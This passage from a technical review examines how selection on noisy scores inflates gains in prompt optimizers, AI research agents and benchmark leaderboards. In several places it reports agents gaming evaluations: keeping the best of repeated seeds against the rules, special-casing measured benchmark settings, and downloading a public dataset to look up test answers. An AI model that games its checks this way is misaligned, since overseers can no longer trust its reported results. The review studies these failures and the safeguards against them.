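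*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) turns the test into a series of bets. The procedure starts with a stake of 1 and bets half of it on the new version at each item where the two versions differ. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The procedure accepts the new version as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins if there are no losses. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The procedure can therefore stop early without raising the rate of false acceptances.

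*Select-then-confirm* picks the best rewrite on half of the items and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.

A *Bayes threshold* takes into account how good rewrites usually are. Let μ be the average true effect of a rewrite, s the standard deviation of the true effects and e the noise in a measured gain. If the errors are independent, the best rewrite is worth accepting when its measured gain exceeds

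−μ × e² / s²

In the pilot for the 1.5B model on TREC, μ was −9.4 points after the first round and s was 7.1. With 10 points of noise, the loop should therefore accept a rewrite only if it scores about 19 points higher. Using sixteen times as many items would cut the noise to 2.5 points and the threshold to about 1 point. The greedy rule's threshold of zero is right only if rewrites have no effect on average.

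#### Single decisions and whole runs

The stricter rules did better than the greedy rule when Hu and Tang tested one decision at a time on 16 fresh items. The average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The average decision raised it by 0.06 points under both the significance test and select-then-confirm, by 0.02 under PACE and by 0.28 under the Bayes threshold. The stricter rules helped mainly by accepting fewer changes. The greedy rule accepted a change in 44 percent of decisions and the Bayes threshold in 8 percent, but more than half of the changes each rule accepted were harmful.

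The advantage disappeared over whole runs. The table shows the pre-registered results with 16 items, as held-out gains in points. The last two columns cover all 32 runs of each rule.

| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K | Accepted changes | Harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 | 69 | 19 |
| Significance test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 0 |
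| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 | 31 | 5 |
| Bayes threshold | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 | 50 | 15 |

The Bayes threshold ended 2.1 points below greedy on average, with a 95 percent interval from 4.3 below to 0.1 above. Select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below greedy. With 64 items, greedy again had the highest average of the four methods.

One likely reason is that the first rewrites on TREC were valuable, and a strict rule with only 16 items rejects most of them. The significance test accepted no harmful changes but missed most of the available improvement. Lock-in may also have made the greedy rule stricter than it looks. The Bayes threshold depends on the quality of its pilot, and it did worst on GSM8K, where the pilot was a single run.

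REUSE had a similar outcome: it accepted no false changes, but its final classifier was no better than the greedy rule's.

ZayxShawn reported better results for PACE, using Qwen2.5 models and a reused set of 40 items. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful line, and removing it was known to improve results greatly. PACE accepted that removal and no other change. The greedy rule accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 percent of them brought no gain on 120 separate items. With the 1.5B model, both rules ended with the same accuracy. With the 3B model, PACE gained 74 points and the greedy rule gained 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five runs that the difference could be due to chance.

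In another experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly. The greedy rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and the smallest model lost 4.9 points. PACE accepted almost no changes, and an ordinary significance test did about as well. Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs did not reproduce this kind of loss. PACE's guarantee covers only one fixed candidate tested on fresh items, so it does not hold if the candidate was first chosen as the best of several rewrites or if the items are reused.

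#### A strict rule that did win

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found a large benefit from a stricter rule for accepting edits. They worked with SkillOpt, an optimizer that edits a document of instructions for an agent and normally follows a greedy rule, accepting any edit that raises the selection score. Their rule counts each newly broken item at least as heavily as each newly solved one, requires a significant result, and limits the share of previously solved items that an edit may break. It had the highest final score in all 20 combinations of four language models and five benchmarks, and beat the greedy rule by 8.73 points on average.

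Most of that gain, 6.20 points, came from comparing the versions item by item, before the significance test was added. Greedy edits often broke a large share of the items already solved, up to 46 percent on one benchmark, so protecting solved items may matter more for long agent documents than for Hu and Tang's short instructions. But the published scores have no error bars, and Wang and colleagues tuned the rule's three settings on held-out data, while the greedy rule has nothing to tune. They acknowledge that the rule doesn't control the error rate over a whole run, because it reuses the validation set.

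### GEPA and MIPROv2

The overstatement also appears in widely used prompt optimizers. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. In each step it runs one of them on a few training examples and has a language model read the results and rewrite the prompt. If the rewrite does better on those examples, GEPA scores it on the full validation set. At the end it returns the prompt with the highest validation score. MIPROv2, as Hu and Tang used it, writes 16 instructions at the start and then uses earlier scores to decide what to try next.

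Hu and Tang ran both with Qwen3.5-4B as the model being instructed and the larger Qwen3.8-27B as the writer. The table shows gains in points, averaged over five runs.

| Optimizer, start and task | 16 items: measured | 16 items: held-out | 256 items: measured | 256 items: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, one sentence, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, one sentence, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
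| GEPA, good prompt, TREC | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, good prompt, Banking77 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, one sentence, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA's validation scores overstated the gain by 19 to 27 points. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so this doesn't cast doubt on them. Where the overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula for a fixed pool predicted, probably because earlier validation scores had already shaped the pool.

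A similar gap appeared with a much stronger model. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA on an agent that runs on GPT-5.4 and writes reports with citations. Language-model judges scored the reports. After GEPA had tested just seven versions, the average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks, but only from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 tasks about other topics. The gain was therefore about 0.12 larger on the validation tasks, and about 0.03 of that difference arose because the starting prompt happened to score lower on them.

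Lumer and colleagues conclude that the gap came from choosing among prompts using few tasks and a noisy judge. Nearly half of the winning prompt was memorized answers to training questions, but these don't seem to explain the gap, because they didn't raise the score even on the training questions, and the validation tasks shared no topics with the training tasks.

### Comparing a gain with what luck would produce

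An optimizer's log can be used to check whether luck alone could explain a gain. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) ran this check on GEPA and SkillOpt with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*. They subtracted the starting version's score from the winner's on each item and shifted the differences to average zero. They then flipped the signs of these differences at random to create each simulated candidate, generated as many candidates as the optimizer had scored, and kept the best. They repeated this simulation 20,000 times.

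The tasks were HotpotQA, where answering a question requires facts from several paragraphs, and MATH-500. All gains are in points.

| Optimizer and task | Candidates scored | Measured gain | Best gain from luck: median | Best gain from luck: 95th percentile | Held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 0.8 | 5.9 | 9.1 | −6.2 |
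| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.4 |

SkillOpt and GEPA both showed a 6-point gain on MATH-500. Luck alone would produce about that much for SkillOpt, which scored 20 candidates on 50 items. Luck was an unlikely explanation for the gain from GEPA, which scored three candidates on 100 items, and this was the only gain that clearly held up. The simulation treats candidates as independent, so it probably overestimates the gain from luck when they are near-copies of each other.

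GEPA's new prompt produced a real but narrow gain on MATH-500. It led to correct scores on 18 problems that had previously been marked wrong. In 12 of them, the original prompt had produced no usable final answer, and in the other six, the answer was correct but in a format that the scorer rejected. Giummarra and colleagues found no case in which the new prompt had corrected faulty mathematics.

A gain can also fail to carry over for reasons other than luck. With Qwen3.8-27B on HotpotQA, SkillOpt raised the selection score from 62.0 to 77.6, but on held-out questions the result was 3.2 points worse than the plain prompt. This is the most striking reversal in the study, but it doesn't look like a winner's curse, because the final version scored slightly higher on the held-out questions (78.9) than on the selection set. The plain prompt scored 82.2 on the held-out questions, far above the 62.0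 from which SkillOpt had started on the selection set. SkillOpt's starting version included a wrapper and a short skill document that the plain prompt lacked, so the selection gain and the held-out loss were probably measured against different baselines.

### More validation or more candidates

The trade-off between items and candidates described earlier applies to optimizers with a fixed budget. In Hu and Tang's experiments, MIPROv2 used nearly the same 16 instructions regardless of validation set size, and using 256 items doubled its real gain on TREC. GEPA's validation counted against a fixed budget, and its pool shrank from 91 prompts with 16 items to 9 with 256. Its real gain was no larger with 256 items, although the measured gain was far more accurate.

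*RoboPhD* (Borthwick, Ash and Galczak, 2026) examined this trade-off for programs that solve puzzles, schedule cloud computing, query databases and answer questions about financial documents. Each optimizer had 1,500 evaluations. Reducing GEPA's validation set from 200 items to 100 let it explore about 13 candidates instead of 7, and its test results improved on all four tasks. Results also improved on all four for Autoresearch, in which a coding agent repeatedly edits a program and keeps any change that scores better on validation. On the tasks scored by accuracy, the improvements ranged from 1 to 9 percentage points, but the published comparison has no error bars.

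The RoboPhD system uses no validation set. In each round, three programs compete on 20 randomly drawn training examples. The results update the programs' Elo ratings, which were originally developed to rank chess players, and help a language model write the next program. Twenty examples are too few to reliably rank programs with similar accuracy. If three programs have true accuracies of 70, 69 and 68 percent, the best one wins only 45 percent of the rounds. But each round draws new examples, so a program can't keep benefiting from the same ones that happened to favor it.

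RoboPhD beat GEPA and Autoresearch on three of the four tasks. On the puzzles it scored 65.8 percent, compared with 58.5 and 54.2. The Elo ratings may not be the main reason, because a simpler version that kept the winner of each two-program contest did better on two tasks and worse on the other two. Borthwick and colleagues suggest that much of the advantage over Autoresearch came from other features, such as detailed comparisons of the programs' errors.

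*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) separates exploration from validation. Its optimizer first builds a pool of 100 prompts, checking each new one only on the few training questions that triggered the revision. It then validates 20 of them fully and returns the best. One or the other of its two variants led GEPA in seven of ten comparisons, although GEPA used 30 full validations. This is weak evidence of better prompts, because if all three methods were equally good, one of the two variants would still come first about two-thirds of the time.

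### Checking the gain before and after

Hu and Tang recommend measuring a loop's gain on held-out items. They scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 such items. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the number a 20-round loop with 16 selection items uses to score candidates.

The check was tested on 151 runs with 16 selection items, where the true gain averaged 6.2 points. The gain measured on the selection set was 10.8 points too high on average, and its typical (root-mean-square) error was 15.5 points. Shrinking each accepted gain by the loop's own estimate of the reliability ratio needed no new items and removed nearly all of the average bias, but the typical error was still 10.7 points. The 64-item check had no average bias and a typical error of 5.7 points.

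An error of almost 6 points in a single run is about as large as the average gain. Doubling the check to 128 items reduces the error only to 4.4 points, and Hu and Tang estimate that measuring gains of a few points reliably would take a few hundred items. In loops that already selected on 256 items, the gain on the selection set was 1.8 points too high on average. Its typical error was still smaller than that of a 64-item check, at 4.7 points compared with 6.7.

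## AI research agents that try many solutions

AI research agents change whole programs, whereas prompt optimisers change only a page or so of instructions. An agent writes code that trains a model or analyses data, runs it, reads the score and decides what to try next, often repeating this for days. Its scores are harder to trust than a prompt optimiser's because the agent often writes the scoring code too.

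### How the agents search

The simplest research agents use the greedy loop described earlier, with a single current program. Others keep a whole population of programs. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, describe an agent of this kind, which runs on eight GPUs (the chips that train most models):

1. A coordinating program stores every solution so far and ranks them by score.
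2. Whenever one of eight workers is free, the coordinator picks a parent solution for it. The chance of picking the solution with rank r out of N is proportional to (N − r + 1)^5.
3. The worker, a language model that can run code, tries out changes to the parent and submits a new solution. In 15 percent of cases it receives two parents to combine.
4. The coordinator adds the new solution and its score to the population.

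In a population of 100, the top ten solutions supply nearly half of the parents. A high score therefore affects what the agent tries along the way as well as which solution it selects at the end.

The researchers tested the agent on 30 competitions from MLE-bench, which gives agents old Kaggle competitions and compares their results with those of human entrants. Their main measure was the percentile rank, the share of the other entries that the agent's solution would have beaten. The agent averaged 76.0 after 72 hours. When the workers started from scratch each time and the agent kept the best result, it averaged 65.2, with little gain after the first 24 hours. Building on earlier scores is useful, but a wrong score can then misdirect the rest of the search.

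### Where the noise comes from

MLE-bench gives an agent labelled training data, and many agents choose how to split it into training and validation sets. If each new program makes its own random split, the programs are scored on different validation sets, some easier than others.

Training is also random. *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) measured this on a task in which agents edit a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score is the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. Across random seeds, the same program's score had a standard deviation of about 0.0007, while a whole search typically improved the score by about 0.02. The large early improvements clearly exceed this noise, but many of the later ones are too small to distinguish from it.

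Some errors come from the scoring code. In one competition, the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie. An agent stored the correct results as text labels but set the scoring function to look for the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned an error of zero whatever the predictions were, so the search treated an unremarkable model as perfect.

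Bugs like this resemble the rare but very large errors that ruin best-of-n sampling. If one program in 200 has such a bug, a search that tries 500 programs has a 92 percent chance of finding at least one buggy program. No program without the bug can outscore it. In a population search, its descendants will probably inherit the bug and fill the top ranks.

### Overfitting or noise on MLE-bench

Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, compared choosing which of an agent's solutions to submit by validation score with choosing by test score. Using the test score would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. They also found that performance could get worse as the search went on, which they attributed to overfitting.

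The 9 to 13 points overstate what better validation could achieve, because choosing a candidate by its test score and then reporting that same score exaggerates the result, as it did in Fregonara and colleagues' experiments.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues proposed a different explanation for the decline. (Toledo is one of the joint first authors of the newer paper, so this is largely a team revising its own account.) They suspected that the agents were not fitting their programs too closely to the validation data, but were being misled by inconsistent scoring. To test this, they divided each competition's labelled data once and used the same division in every run:

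- The agent could see 80 percent of the data and train on it.
- The coordinator used another 10 percent to score solutions during the search. The agent saw the scores but not the labels.
- The last 10 percent played no part in the search and served only to choose the final submission.

The coordinator did all the scoring in a separate environment. The researchers then measured the result on the competition's own test set. For comparison, they ran the agent the older way, letting it choose its own validation splits and report its own scores. The table shows the average percentile rank.

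| Scoring | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Chosen and reported by the agent | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text gives slightly smaller differences, 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. It also describes a decline under self-reported scoring, but the table shows a plateau. The drop from 56.8 to 56.3 is far smaller than the standard error of about 4 points, and the share of gold medals rose slightly over the same period. The evidence is therefore stronger that self-reported scoring stopped progress than that it reversed progress.

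Most of the difference appeared within the first three hours, so fixed scoring helped mainly by giving the agent better information from the start, and less by preventing a late decline.

#### Lucky splits are a winner's curse

Choosing among noisy scores produces a winner's curse even if no program has adapted to any particular item, so noise and overfitting need not be rival explanations for an inflated score. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs whose true accuracies average 80 percent, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The agent scores each program on a separate draw of 1,000 validation items, which adds nearly independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. By the earlier formulas, the winner appears to be 4.0 points better than the average program but is actually 1.6 points better.

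Now suppose that all 100 programs are scored on the same 1,000 items and their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The winner's measured advantage falls to 3.0 points, but its real advantage rises to 2.1, so using the same split for every program leads to a better choice without any additional data.

Letting programs choose their own tests also favours those with the noisiest scores, such as a program that validates on only 200 items.

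But lucky splits probably aren't the whole explanation. Some of the agents used five-fold cross-validation, which scores a program on all the labelled data, so luck affects the score less. Noise that follows a bell curve would normally slow a search, not make its results worse. If performance really declined in the earlier work, rare large errors such as the scoring bug are a more likely cause. The experiment can't separate these causes, because it fixed the splits, hid the labels and took the scoring away from the agent at the same time.

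#### What remains of overfitting

The agent could still have overfitted to the fixed 10 percent of the items that guided its search. To check, Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose the final submission using those items instead of the untouched ones. The results were almost the same, and test performance kept improving throughout the 72 hours. Choosing by test score would have added only about 4 points of percentile rank, and part of that gain is again due to luck on the test.

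This is good evidence that reusing the search items did little harm to the final programs. The scores on those items could still have been too high, because a search can find better programs while increasingly overstating how good they are. The researchers also warn that overfitting could become a problem when agents get more computing power.

### Building on wins that were not real

A false win does more damage if the agent bases its next experiments on it. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by analysing the logs of existing agent runs. They used a language model to extract what the agent concluded from each experiment, then compared this with the logged result. They counted an improvement as real if it beat the run's best result so far.

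The table covers 150 experiments on chip design and 310 on the nanoGPT speedrun, where agents try to train a small language model faster.

| Agent's conclusion | Speedrun: real improvement | Speedrun: built on later | Chip design: real improvement | Chip design: built on later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 91% | 29% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| None stated | 3% | 33% | 31% | 51% |

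On the speedrun, the agents' conclusions contained some information, but most of the improvements they claimed were not real. Shi and colleagues explain that running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most changes to the configuration did. The agents still built on nearly all of the claimed improvements, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60 percent) started from one that was not real. On chip design, an experiment that the agent called an improvement was no more likely to be one than an experiment it didn't comment on.

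The standard for a real improvement is strict: an agent that correctly found a change to be better than its starting point would still count as wrong if an earlier experiment had done better. Building on a change that does nothing wastes effort but is otherwise fairly harmless. The speedrun figures come from only a few runs, so they may not be typical of research agents.

Agents sometimes choose lucky results on purpose. Shi and colleagues found four violations of the evaluation rules by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on another benchmark, where agents fine-tune small language models. In three of them, the agent had rerun one training recipe with different seeds and kept the best score.

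### Searches that did not transfer

The clearest example of overfitting by an agent comes from *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Testing these agents is expensive, so the researchers tried to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on only 32.

Researchers asked a coding agent to invent a method for choosing 32 tasks and turning the results into a prediction. The agent had results from six models. The researchers scored each method by cross-validation, leaving out one model at a time. The agent saw only the resulting validation error and could revise its method as often as it liked. The researchers withheld a seventh model's results from the agent and used them to test every method.

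As the search tried 34 methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, but the error on the seventh model rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

The validation set had many results but only six models, and the aim was to predict results for new models. There are about 10^27 ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, so many choices will match six models very closely by chance. One held-out model is too few to measure the true error precisely, but an error of 4 points is clearly incompatible with 0.01. The agent saw only one number per method, but that is enough to overfit a validation set this small when the number is exact.

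#### Programs that were fast only where someone measured

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, ran greedy searches for faster GPU programs on 22 computing tasks with three leading language models. The search timed each new program on a few settings, such as particular input sizes, and kept it if it was faster than the current program. Gallego then timed the final program on a setting the search had never used.

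In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5 percent faster than the original on the measured settings. In 37 of these, the gain carried over to the new setting. The other 16 failed for different reasons:

- Nine programs were tuned to the measured settings and slow, or no faster than before, on others. One was 8.1 times as fast as the original on the measured settings but 10 percent slower on the new one.
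- Two gave wrong answers on the new setting.
- Three used a strategy that suited only the measured sizes or data.
- Two were sound, but the original program was already running close to the hardware's limit on the new setting, so no program could have been much faster.

One program detected the measured case and handled it separately, and the search kept the program because it was faster. Nobody had told the models to exploit the test.

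These failures arose mostly because the handful of settings tested didn't represent all the others, rather than from a winner's curse in the narrow sense. The timings were accurate, and repeating them would have given the same answer. Unlike the short strategies in the compression experiments, a program has room for a special rule for each tested setting. Testing on more varied settings would therefore help.

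### Searches that did transfer

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report a large search whose results mostly held up. The project, from Anthropic's fellows program, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train undesirable behaviour out of small language models. The agents worked on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and invented facts. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method had a limit of about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

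For each problem, the agents searched for methods that scored well on three to five public benchmarks. They knew the benchmarks' names and saw the scores, but not the test questions. The researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed on each benchmark. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them before taking a root. A method that closed 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero, rather than the 40 percent an ordinary average would give, so a lucky result on one benchmark was not enough to win.

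The researchers withheld three things from the search:

- *Another benchmark for the same problem.* The agents never learned that it existed. The top method beat the original model on it for all ten problems. If the methods had no effect there, this would happen by chance about once in a thousand times.
- *Larger models.* The researchers applied a leading method for each problem to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement persisted.
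- *Conversations with an automated auditor.* A tool called Petri tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. The trained models did better than the originals for almost every problem and length of conversation.

Transfer was weaker when the agents had less varied feedback, and the result didn't generalise when they searched on only one benchmark. The researchers had used the withheld benchmark to choose among the leading methods before using it again on the larger models, so the evidence from those models is slightly less independent than it looks. The Petri results are the cleanest test because the researchers made no choices with them in this part of the study. In a separate experiment with two much larger models, Petri's scores guided the search, so they could not serve as an independent check.

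These tests show that the methods worked, but they don't show that the measured gains were accurate. Chen and colleagues say that the top score is biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150. This bias matters most for their comparison with human researchers, who contributed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, or about four per problem. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But if all the methods were equally good and their scores equally noisy, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard errors on average. The humans also could not revise their ideas after seeing a score.

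#### Smaller gains on new data

Gao, Fang and Zitnik used a team of AI agents to improve a method for predicting how mutations affect a protein. The agents developed it on data from one laboratory experiment, where the correlation between predicted and measured rankings rose from 0.747 to 0.840. The researchers then froze the method and applied it to all 217 experiments in a standard collection, where the average correlation rose from 0.657 to 0.700. This gain was less than half as large but still substantial. The average squared error, which the agents had not tried to reduce, increased slightly.

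Results can also differ between searches on the same data. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, asked an agent to find a better way of combining economists' forecasts of growth in the euro area. Three independent searches ran 661 experiments in total, using forecasts for 65 quarters up to 2016. Shin added the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished. The table compares the typical forecast error with that of a simple average of the forecasts.

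| Search | Experiments | Up to 2016 | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | −14% | −6% | −14% |
| 2 | 228 | −49% | −19% | −26% |
| 3 | 201 | −19% | +9% | +17% |

The third method looked better than the first during the search but did worse than the simple average on the new data. The second lost more than half of its advantage but was still the best. With only 36 new quarters, none of the differences from the simple average is statistically significant. The pandemic also made 2020 very different from the years the agents had searched over. When 2020 is excluded, the first method keeps its whole advantage. A drop in performance on later data can therefore reflect changed conditions as well as luck in the search.

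### Checking a result before building on it

Gao, Fang and Zitnik call it *champion pollution* when a program that scored well by luck becomes the one that all the agents build on. Their agents therefore follow a rule that accounts for noise, measured by σ, the standard deviation of the score when the same program runs with different seeds.

- If the new program is better than the current one by more than 2σ, it replaces it.
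- If it is better by 2σ or less, the agent runs it again with another seed and accepts it only if it is better both times.
- If it is not better, the agent rejects it.

The table compares this with accepting any better score. It assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and that the current program's recorded score is exactly right.

| True effect of the change | Accepted if the score is better | Accepted under the 2σ rule |
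|---|---|---|
| −1σ | 16% | 3% |
| 0 | 50% | 26% |
| +1σ | 84% | 73% |
| +2σ | 98% | 97% |

The rule rejects most harmful changes and keeps nearly all clearly useful ones. It needs one extra run in doubtful cases, and it still accepts a quarter of the changes that do nothing, so acceptance does not prove that a change helps. The rule also depends on a good estimate of σ. The agents calculate σ from the repeated runs and stop updating it after five pairs, when the estimate is typically still off by about 30 percent.

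In one search, the agents accepted seven changes in 93 experiments, which improved the language-model score by 0.0047 in total. The average gain per change was about 0.0007, roughly one standard deviation of the variation between runs, so it is hard to be sure of any one change. The total is more convincing, because running an unchanged program 93 times and keeping the best score would produce an apparent gain of only about 0.0017. But retesting with a second seed protects only against luck in training. All the experiments used the same validation text, and a program that happens to suit that text will score well with any seed.

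### Keeping the final test out of reach

A fresh test set corrects for that second kind of luck. Hambardzumyan and colleagues used separate data for guiding the search, choosing the submission and measuring the result. An unbiased result requires all three sets, because choosing the submission by its score biases that score upward too. Setting this data aside left the agent with 20 percent less training data, but it did much better than when it scored itself.

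The agent must also be unable to learn about the final test. In three of Gallego's tasks, the description accidentally revealed the setting reserved for the final check. Four of the successful programs contained code written for that setting, so their success there proved little. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the searches, this code no longer appeared. One model's first program had been 2.3 times as fast as the original on the reserved setting, but its replacement was about 30 percent slower than the original.

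Hiding the labels is not enough if the agent can find them elsewhere. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also tested their agent on 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. When they read the code, they found problems with five of those results. On a set of questions about financial reports, the agent got a perfect score by downloading the original data set from the internet and looking up the test answers. In the other four cases, it had trained on data from the test's source or started from models probably trained on similar material.

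Chen and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a second model read each method's code before it could run and reject any method that used benchmark data in any form. The operating system also blocked the agents' access to the withheld data. Shin took a simpler approach and kept the final data out of the agent's workspace until the search was over. Even then, the language model may have learned about the years those data covered during its training.

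## Leaderboards and the choice of which model version to publish

The top score on a leaderboard may have been selected twice. A developer may test several versions of a model and publish only the best, and readers then pick out the top entry. Both selections tend to push the winning score above the model's true performance. Anyone with the detailed results can estimate the effect of the readers' selection, but the effect of the developer's selection depends on versions that never appear on the leaderboard.

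### Correcting the top score with smaller samples

Xu and colleagues propose a correction for the readers' selection, which they call RULER. It is a bootstrap that uses every entry's result on every task:

1. Draw m tasks at random from the benchmark's N tasks, allowing repeats. By default m is N^0.9, so a benchmark with 500 tasks gives samples of 268. Each drawn task brings along every entry's result on it, which preserves any errors the entries share.
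2. Rank all the entries by their scores on the drawn tasks.
3. Take the entry in first place and subtract its score on the full benchmark from its score on the drawn tasks. Do the same for every other position.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the excess for each position.
5. Multiply the averages by √(m/N), because a smaller test is noisier than the full one. For 268 of 500 tasks the factor is 0.73.
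6. Subtract the result for each position from the published score in that position.

An ordinary bootstrap would draw a full 500 tasks each time. As with the sixteen prompts earlier, it corrects too little when models are tied, because it treats chance differences between their scores as real, which favors the luckiest model in every new sample.

With fewer tasks, the new noise is large compared with the head starts, and the order again depends on chance. For equally good models with independent bell-curve errors, the method recovers 1/√(1 + m/N) of the true overstatement, which is 71 percent with all 500 tasks, 81 percent with 268 and 98 percent with 22. Xu and colleagues simulated two models whose true accuracies were half a point apart. Their correction reduced the winner's average overstatement by 82 percent, from 1.23 points to 0.22.

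Very small samples also hide real differences between models. In another simulation, one model was right 50 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. The better model almost always won on 500 tasks, so the winner's true overstatement was less than 0.01 points. RULER still subtracted 0.18 points with samples of 268 tasks and 0.82 points with samples of 41.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified measures how many of 500 real software issues from 12 code repositories an AI system can fix. Each entry combines a language model with an agent that runs it. In February 2026 the leaderboard had 173 entries, and two of them tied for first place with 396 issues fixed, or 79.2 percent. Both used Claude 4.5 Opus, but with different agents.

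RULER's adjustment for first place was 1.12 points. Because the two leaders were tied, Xu and colleagues averaged the adjustments for first and second place, which gave 0.90 points and a corrected score of 78.3 percent for both. The third entry's score fell from 78.8 to 78.2 percent, so its gap to the leaders shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1.

The order of the entries is uncertain. The two leaders came first in 30.5 and 29.0 percent of the same samples, and the third entry in 26.4 percent. Xu and colleagues also sort the entries into tiers. For each entry, they find the range of ranks that covers the middle 80 percent of its results. They then go down the leaderboard and add entries to a tier as long as all their ranges share at least one rank. The top tier contained 13 entries, or 24 when the ranges covered 95 percent.

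During 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times. The median rise was 0.8 points, or four tasks, and seven of the rises were smaller than the 0.90-point adjustment. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new record only when their lead exceeds the estimated overstatement, a requirement similar to the Ladder's minimum step. The comparison between the 2025 rises and the adjustment is rough, though. The earlier record was usually too high as well, so some of the error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. The adjustment also comes from the 2026 leaderboard, not the 2025 ones.

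### Results on other benchmarks

Xu and colleagues applied the method to 14 benchmarks. The table shows half of them, with scores in percent.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 1 |
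| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general instructions) | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| WildBench v2 (requests from real users) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The adjustments for first place ranged from 0.1 to 3.9 points and exceeded one point on seven of the 14 benchmarks. The top tier had more than one entry on 12 of the 14.

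The number of tasks mattered more than the number of entries. The adjustment was half a point for AlpacaEval 2, which had 208 entries, and three points for the airline test, which had only seven. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce its expected overstatement to half a point.

### How well the correction works

Xu and colleagues tested RULER against known answers by simulating 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how many points the winner's score was from its true performance under several corrections.

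| Correction | Average error | Typical (root-mean-square) error |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| RULER | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Shrinkage | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated splits into halves | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Shrinkage probably did badly because the many weak entries among the 173 raise the reliability ratio without helping to tell the leaders apart. RULER removed most of the bias, but its typical error was still about 1.5 points, so the corrected 78.3 percent is much less precise than its decimal place suggests.

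The researchers also tested RULER on the real benchmarks by ranking the entries on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average size of the error in the top score across the 14 benchmarks from 2.38 points to 0.73, but results varied by benchmark. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the top score was still 3.2 points too high after correction. On LiveBench as a whole, where one model was clearly ahead, the correction changed the error from +0.2 points to −0.6.

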